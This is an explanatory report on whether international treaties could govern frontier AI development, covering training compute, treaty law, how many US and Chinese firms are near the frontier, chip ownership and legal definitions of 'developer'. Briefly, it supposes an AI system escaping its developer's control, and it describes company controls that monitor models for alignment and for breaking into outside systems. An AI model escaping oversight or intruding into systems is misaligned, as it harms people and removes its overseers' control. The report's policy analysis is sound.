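# Can international treaties govern frontier AI development, and who counts as a developer?

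## What is a frontier AI treaty, and why would the number of developers matter?

A frontier AI treaty would be a written, legally binding agreement between states about how they and the companies under their jurisdiction develop or use frontier AI. *Frontier AI* here means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, from writing software to analysing data. A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains frontier AI systems. Interest in such a treaty comes partly from the small number of companies that can build these systems, most of them in the United States and China, which means an agreement might need few signatures. The strength of that argument depends first on what it takes to build a frontier model.

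### Building a frontier model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. Software sets the weights through training, in which it shows the model examples, measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and filter a very large amount of text, images and other data. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with human feedback, or with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. It uses less computing but a lot of labour. A *training run* is one such process from start to finish.

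*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that provide computing capacity. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for the chips that developers were buying in bulk in 2023 and 2024, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 145 days. With 10,000 chips it takes four years, and the model is out of date long before it is finished.

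The size of that example is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the largest run the group knew of when it wrote its summary of findings, and newer models have probably passed it. According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports earlier growth, with OpenAI's GPT-4 taking roughly 10,000 times as much compute as its GPT-2.

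The largest AI data centres can use as much electricity as a city. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the biggest in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with San Diego's average of about 800. Epoch AI's power figures are estimates, often inferred from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The site represents about $35 billion of capital. One training run costs far less, because a data centre serves many runs and customers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

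The frontier also moves quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. The original run took 90 to 100 days and was at the limit of what was possible less than three years earlier. So the claim that few actors can build frontier AI applies only to the largest current runs, and may not hold for runs the size of those from a few years ago.

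Data and skilled researchers matter too, but outsiders have trouble counting them. A dataset fits on disks, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change employers. Chips are physical, expensive and made in very few factories, so most proposals for controlling AI development start with them. Model weights are harder to control because after training they are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

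### Treaties, declarations, pledges and laws

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty, for its own purposes, as a written agreement between states that international law governs. Companies such as OpenAI and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek therefore could not be parties to one. The American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) also allow state agencies and intergovernmental organisations to be parties to an international agreement. Under these rules, the parties must intend to be legally bound, and the wording should normally be precise enough to judge whether a party has done what it agreed to do. A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding, so even a "memorandum of understanding" can bind its parties.

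In American usage, a "treaty" is an agreement that the president submits to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service briefing *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* uses "executive agreements" for binding agreements that are not submitted to the Senate as treaties. The broader international sense of "treaty," which covers both, is more useful for considering whether two rivals can commit themselves to each other.

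A political declaration also comes from governments, but they intend it to have political or moral weight, not legal force. The example in the American rules is the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 settlement on security and cooperation in Europe. A government that ignores such a declaration may damage its reputation, but it has not broken a legal obligation.

A company pledge is weaker in a different way, because the company can usually revise it when circumstances change unless a contract or statute gives it force. This is true even of a sincere promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Domestic law does bind companies, through regulators, courts and fines. A legislature can regulate developers that operate or sell in its territory, but it has little power over a rival's laboratory abroad.

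A treaty therefore takes two steps to bind a developer. If two governments agree to ban training runs above a certain size, each must then turn its promise to the other into a rule that its own companies have to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that some treaty provisions are "non-self-executing" in the United States, meaning that they bind the country internationally but create no obligation that an American court can enforce. If the limit were in such a provision, then without further legislation a company could exceed it and put the United States in breach of the treaty without breaking any American law.

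Belfield suggests that the second step might require developers to notify their government before a frontier training run, describe how they protect the weights from theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. A government could make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. Each government has to know what its own companies are doing and convince a foreign government that it knows. Where the state itself runs or directs the development, the domestic regulator is no longer independent of the developer, so verification depends more on the foreign check.

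### What an agreement might do

A treaty could "govern" frontier AI in several ways, which differ greatly in what they require of the parties. Under the mildest kind of agreement, parties would share information, such as notices of large training runs, accident reports and test results. Safety standards go further by requiring developers to act, for example by passing an evaluation or guarding their model weights to a set level. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency for this purpose, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Even standards raise a technical problem, because a foreign evaluator has to be sure that the model being tested is the one in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses this problem at length.

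An agreement could also require *pacing*, which means deliberately restricting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. One method is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre operator might show that it had kept to a cap. The operator would log what its chips had done, inspectors would check the log, and the operator would then argue that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. A full pause is the extreme case of pacing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a pause in which two countries stop advancing capabilities but continue safety research.

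Finally, governments could ban a class of systems outright. The class usually proposed is *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. A ban has to identify the prohibited systems before they exist, but as Belfield notes, people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. A ban would therefore probably need a proxy for capability that inspectors can measure before training, and compute is the obvious one.

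The more ambitious the agreement, the more tempting it is to cheat. A state gains little by concealing an accident report, but it could gain a significant lead by training in secret while its rival pauses. The rival knows this when it decides whether to sign, which is why the number of parties gets most attention in discussions of pacing and prohibition.

### The small-numbers argument

In outline the argument runs as follows.

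1. Few organisations can build frontier AI.
2. Those organisations sit in few states.
3. A few states can bargain with one another and monitor one another.
4. Therefore an agreement to govern frontier AI is feasible.

Belfield argues that international governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies because frontier training needs huge, visible infrastructure. The supply chain behind those companies is even narrower. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports. He says this argument assumes that progress will keep coming largely from more compute. Better algorithms, or ways of spreading one training run across many small sites, would weaken it.

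The number of governments a treaty needs depends on policy as well as on where the companies are located. Scher and Thiergart point out that measures that concentrate compute, such as export controls on chips, reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. They frame their work around how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a two-party agreement.

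The third premise comes from the theory of international cooperation. In October 1985, the journal *World Politics* published a set of essays on how governments cooperate when no authority stands above them, including a concluding essay by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane. The essays consider three conditions: what each party stands to gain or lose, whether the parties expect to deal with each other again, and how many parties there are.

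In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two rivals does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off when both race than when both hold back. If they meet only once, neither has a reason to keep a promise to hold back. If they expect to meet repeatedly, each can answer cheating with cheating, and the prospect of losing all future cooperation may outweigh the gain from breaking the deal today. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives three reasons why this mechanism works less well as players are added.

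One reason is that a common interest is harder to find and negotiate in a larger group. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to reach an understanding, with the summer of 1914, when it was hard even to establish whose interests counted. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to respond. There are more relationships to monitor, since two states form one pair and twenty form 190. Punishment is also harder to target. Retaliation between two parties falls on the cheat, but a state that retaliates by abandoning a twenty-member agreement hurts the nineteen others, most of whom did nothing wrong, and the whole arrangement may unravel.

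Gan applies this theory to AI, citing Axelrod and Keohane for the view that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and there are few players. He judges that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. He treats this as a reason to examine the terms of an agreement, since each side must still be able to act in time if the other advances in secret.

Oye warns that repetition helps cooperation only if one round does not transform the next. He also warns that a surprise attack that cripples the victim is in effect a game played once, because the victim may be unable to retaliate later. If a secret advance in AI could be decisive in the same way, two parties would face the same problem as twenty.

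The other warning is that limiting a treaty to fewer parties usually shrinks the gains from cooperation and can impose losses on outsiders, who then have a motive to undermine it. Sometimes a treaty with only a few members can't work at all. Two countries can open their markets to each other without involving anyone else, but an embargo on a critical technology can fail if a single supplier keeps selling. Whether a small treaty could govern frontier AI depends largely on which of these cases it resembles.

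Even if the premises hold, they show only that an agreement is feasible, not that it would work. One objection is that capabilities spread beyond their developers. Some companies publish *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download. Others can also acquire abilities they did not develop through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed open-weight models only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A treaty among developers might therefore control where a capability first appears but have little influence over who has it a year later.

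The other objection would apply even if the number of developers stayed small. Having few developers limits how many actors can make a dangerous decision, but one developer, or one system that had escaped its developer's control, might still harm people in countries that had no part in the agreement.

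## How many actors can build the most capable AI systems?

The small-numbers argument rests on the premise that few organisations can build frontier AI. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the frontier. About six more companies are within a year of them, and at least five others could probably afford to join. Some of these companies, along with others, own the data centres that much of the industry rents. How many actors a treaty must cover depends on its purpose. A limit on record-breaking training runs has to cover the companies that could attempt one, while a rule about a particular dangerous capability also has to cover everyone who will reach that capability while the treaty is in force.

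| Test | Count, December 2026 | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| At the frontier now | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (US) |
| Behind it by about a year or less | about 6 | Meta, SpaceXAI (US); Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, probably Alibaba (China) |
| Further back, but probably able to afford a frontier run | at least 5 | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia (US); ByteDance, Tencent (China) |
| Owning chips that other developers rent | about 6 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX (US) |

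No company appears twice in the top three rows, which add up to about fourteen organisations, all of them American or Chinese.

### At the frontier and close behind it

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Test scores mostly support this description. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored in between, so Meta could be counted as a fourth contender. But Gul leaves it out, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Meta as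 spending heavily to catch up.

SpaceXAI, the former xAI, is on the list mostly because of its compute, although its Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in July 2025, three months after o3 came out. Alibaba's place is the least secure of the nine. Its Qwen3-Max scored slightly above DeepSeek's V3.2 on the same index in late 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that its newer Qwen 4 met with little enthusiasm.

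Gul would make the Chinese list much longer. He counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and MiniMax, and points out that newcomers rise quickly. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But traffic is a poor test of capability, because customers also choose models on price. Another of his examples, ByteDance's Seedance, is a video generator, not a general-purpose system. Gul's evidence supports the claim that China has many competent developers. So does CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remarked that a growing number of companies had reached China's domestic frontier. But Gul's evidence doesn't show how many Chinese developers are within a year of the American frontier.

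The table omits Europe, perhaps unfairly. In May 2025, the French company Mistral released Medium 3, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. That was a lag of only seven months, but the score had a wide margin of error and is now old.

### What a lag in months measures

Since 2023, American developers have built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also assumes a seven-month gap in planning a hypothetical treaty. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated the gap at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimated it at six and a half. ChinaTalk's estimate starts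 from Epoch AI's data, so it is not a separate measurement.

Epoch AI and CAISI both give each model a single score using item response theory, a method from exam research. They treat models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and a statistical program finds the values that best fit all the results. China's lag is the time since American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score.

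CAISI (2026) used this method to place DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months. Eight months is the better figure because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and used some that were not public. That lag is a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

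Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding. The blogger scaling01 calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 trailed the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark.

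Kimi K3 did worse on tests of hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, included a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. Depending on the measure, the same model can therefore be one month or five months behind, and even further behind in hacking, which matters for security.

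All these figures are backward-looking. Scaling01 also estimates how long Chinese developers will need to match an existing American model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on current trends the first Chinese model with the same score would arrive in March 2027, about 11 months later, with a plausible range of nine to 14 months. This projection depends on an estimated score for Mythos, but it would be more useful to negotiators than the usual figure because they need to know how long a new capability will stay with the companies that first develop it.

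The lag also changes with each release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, were six to ten months behind in cyber capabilities through most of 2025. By July it had found a lag of four to seven months (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). In August Z.ai (Zhipu) said that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). By autumn the gap seemed to be growing again, as Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation could stretch the general lag to nine months.

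Some reports put the top American and Chinese models near parity. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index measured a gap of 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%. Scores can be close even when the lag in months is large, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test. For example, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 78% and 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

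According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better unreleased models than Z.ai and Moonshot do, because the American companies often spend months testing a model before release while Chinese companies publish sooner. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason. The two-month figure is one writer's estimate, but adding some time seems right. An agreement on training would have to deal with these unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

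### Can only the United States build a frontier model?

In *America First*, mtslive argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and that Chinese developers follow by learning from American ones. If so, slowing the American companies might slow everyone, even without a treaty. mtslive acknowledges that this is speculation without much empirical support.

On a strict reading, the claim about the present is correct, since no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. The claim about dependence also has some support. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones.

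Though 14 months behind, China can still build very capable systems. At its current pace, it would reach today's American level in early 2028, and an American pause of more than 14 months would give it time to overtake the United States. The one-country view is therefore a reasonable basis for a short American slowdown, but plans for a longer one have to count China as well.

### Who could afford to join

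In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that a frontier system can cost billions of dollars. Amazon and Microsoft can pay that, and they already own the chips. Both have internal divisions that work on large models, although Epoch AI considers these divisions much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, also trains its own models.

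Money and hardware do not appear to be enough to build the most capable AI systems. Epoch AI estimated that most of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went into research and experiments, not final training runs. A newcomer that paid for one large run would still lack the results of those experiments and the people who had learned from them. Many actors, including many governments, have a billion dollars to spend, but most of them could not use the money well at first.

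American rules prevent ByteDance and Tencent from buying the best chips, so they have rented them instead. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance runs a cluster of top Nvidia chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government has since tightened its rules on such rentals. The number of Chinese companies that could attempt a frontier training run therefore depends partly on US policy.

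Data centres can be built quickly. Finke cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt site will take 12 months. A rich company or state that could obtain the chips might have the necessary hardware within a year.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most frontier developers do not own the computers they train on, so the lists of developers and chip owners are quite different. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five of the "hyperscalers" that own most large data centres, together held 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

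The unit is the H100-equivalent, the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have supplied, then assigns them to owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

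The method has several weaknesses. Real performance varies with the task. Suppliers usually record a sale before the chips are running, sometimes months before. Some data centres have several owners, and the figures leave out chips smuggled to China. The data also identify a chip's owner but not the country it is in, which an inspector would need to know. The 71% figure is therefore a good guide to how concentrated ownership is, but a less exact one to how much working compute each owner has.

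Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute each of five American developers used for research, training and running its models.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
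| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Even the smallest of these fleets, SpaceXAI's, could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 24 days if it did nothing else. This assumes the rate in the earlier example, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second.

The quality of the evidence differs between developers. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI used this to estimate its number of chips. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gave almost the same answer. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the main source as a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much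 on cloud computing in 2025. For Google and Meta, it is difficult to divide the parent company's chips between its AI laboratory and its other businesses. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first.

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then, so the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, even allowing for chips that were not yet running. The rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, or do scientific and commercial work.

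OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. OpenAI's main suppliers have been Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic's have been Amazon and Google. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but says about half of its capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Google DeepMind's competitors. Meta owned about a tenth and had no cloud business in early 2026, which is why it is missing from the table's last row. SpaceX, by contrast, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

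A government could therefore enforce a treaty's limit on training through data center owners as well as developers. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was its main or only user. Inspectors checking Anthropic's training would have to visit a site that Amazon owns. But the owners are not neutral, because Google competes with Anthropic while renting it chips, and Amazon and Microsoft earn money when their customers train larger models.

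### Has the list grown or shrunk?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. He named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, possibly Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek in China. A few months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put the number at five to ten firms in the United States alone. Belfield's figure in 2024 was five to ten companies worldwide.

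The three companies that Amodei named without hesitation are still the leaders. The group close behind them has grown from about three developers to six, and all the growth is in China. Carnegie's range still fits. The United States has five developers at or near the frontier, or eight counting Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Belfield's range fits the nine developers in the top two rows, but not the total of fourteen, which includes companies with the means to join them.

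These numbers come from people who used the word "frontier" loosely, and Amodei was describing his own competitors, so small differences between the counts mean little. The growth in the number of Chinese companies near the frontier is harder to dismiss. When DeepSeek was the only one, an agreement that covered it would have covered the country. Now Beijing would have to restrain at least four companies that compete with each other and with American rivals. A treaty between the United States and China would still have only two parties, but China would have more to do at home to comply with it.

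### The chip supply chain

Belfield compares the makers of nuclear goods with the steps in the AI supply chain where only one to three firms supply the world. Focusing on these steps is fair because a country that cannot complete one of them cannot make the finished chip. The most extreme case is the machinery that prints the finest circuits. 80,000 Hours notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced version, and that the American and Dutch governments have blocked its sale to China since 2019.

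China also cannot yet make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips used Chinese-made memory. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reviews China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data and concludes that the binding limit is the supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn that into frontier-scale compute.

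A narrow supply chain lets a few governments slow down new entrants, but it gives them much less control over chips already in use and doesn't fully cut off access to new ones. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, through legal purchases, smuggling and above all rental abroad. China is also building its own supply. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Those chips are still far weaker, with Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT rated at 2 petaFLOPS for the simplest calculations and Nvidia's Rubin at 50, but LongCat shows that a competitive model can now be built without the American supply chain.

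### What could change the count

Rising costs would leave very few companies able to build the most capable systems. Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, and would need a five-gigawatt data centre and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI already sees OpenAI and Anthropic gaining a larger share of the world's compute. If their joint share is 20% and their compute grows a third faster than everyone else's, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

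That growth cannot continue for long. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories make more chips. Epoch AI expects this to happen within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. Followers might then find it easier to catch up, though they would have to compete with the leaders for the same chips.

AI systems that do AI research could raise or lower the number of actors able to build the most capable systems. Experiments need chips, so the companies with the most compute may gain the most from automated researchers. Anthropic argues that AI is already speeding up the training of new models, and that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed gaps in export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit from both policies. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that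 automated research might discover methods that need much less training compute. If those methods spread, many more organisations could build systems that now require a giant data centre. Interconnects suggests that self-improvement may instead depend on data from users, which would give Chinese developers an advantage because they tend to release models early. It is too soon to know which effect will be stronger, and a treaty based on today's list of developers would need a way to add parties.

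Governments could change the list of developers more abruptly. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies carry out frontier training runs in a joint project, which would eventually absorb the remaining projects. This would replace several developers with one led by a state. A government outside the agreement could also start its own programme. Finke considers a country that is far behind, obtains enough chips to match the treaty's limit and begins to build. Because the fastest data centre took about four months to build, he recommends requiring four months' notice from any party that wants to leave the treaty. The others would then be free to respond by the time the newcomer was ready to train.

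## Who would count as a developer under a law or treaty?

Test scores are good enough for a rough count of developers. A legal rule has to be more exact, because a company needs to know in advance whether the rule applies to it. Existing laws have no common definition, so a company can count as a developer in the European Union but not in California. The EU definition depends on who put a model on the EU market. In California and New York, it depends on who trained the model and with how much compute, while the US government uses a secret test of hacking ability. China's main rules apply to whoever offers an AI service to the public.

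### The definitions in force

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It can be a company, a person or a public authority, anywhere in the world. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as having *systemic risk*, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

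A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher line, which can mean before training starts. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July, but a guide from the law firm CMS (2026) describes the main duties for general-purpose models as generally unchanged.

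California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, defines two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

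When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Later amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, so the two states' laws should cover much the same companies once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Congress could override both laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft of a federal bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

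The US government's definition has no public threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, instructs several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had finished the details by early August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents or who had seen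 them.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) contain no compute threshold. They apply to organisations that use generative AI to serve the public in mainland China, including through programming interfaces, and they exempt research and development that never reaches the public. They therefore cover a small company's public chatbot but not a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment. Belfield does, however, list a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that tie extra scrutiny to compute.

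### The six companies of the White House Accord

A government can also name the companies instead of defining "developer". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

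Each company promised four layers of control over its own models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any tendency to break into outside systems. An internal team, then an independent auditor or evaluator, checks that those controls work, and a board committee oversees the process. The text allows that governments might later make these steps law. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

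Nvidia is best known for selling chips to the other five companies on this list, but it also develops its own models. In June it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters (individual weights). Tom's Hardware reports that it scored somewhat below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. The Accord's controls cover a company's own models, so they apply to Nemotron but not to Nvidia's chip sales, which matter far more to the spread of frontier AI.

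The main advantage of a named list is certainty about who is covered. Nobody has to measure a training run or argue about what counts as compute, and each company has itself agreed to the terms. The one-page Accord also covers all five American developers at or near the frontier.

The list also has obvious omissions. It includes no Chinese company. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the event without signing. Yet Microsoft and Amazon own much of the hardware on which OpenAI and Anthropic train. A list of names also goes out of date. Elon Musk signed for xAI in September, and by December the White House was listing SpaceX. A treaty would need to specify what happens when a listed company merges, changes its name or moves its research to a new subsidiary.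 It would also have to deal with newcomers that rise as quickly as Xiaomi did, and diplomats rarely amend a treaty within a year. A list would work better as an annex to a general definition, with a quick procedure for adding companies.

### What a definition can measure

Any general definition of "developer" has to be based on something measurable, but each of the obvious measures would cover some organisations it shouldn't and miss some that it should cover.

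| Test | Where it appears | Includes wrongly | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU, California, New York | Developers of older or ordinary models, as compute gets cheaper | Distillers, and developers of small models that reason at length |
| Measured capability | US executive order | Developers of models that excel only at the tested skill | Developers who hide an ability, and dangers that nobody tests for |
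| Spending | A proposal for US law | Companies that spend heavily on other kinds of AI | Frugal developers and secret state budgets |
| Revenue | California, New York (as a second test) | Used alone, almost any big company | Start-ups with investors but no sales, and state laboratories |
| Control of chips | Proposals for treaties | Cloud companies and advertising systems | Developers who rent |

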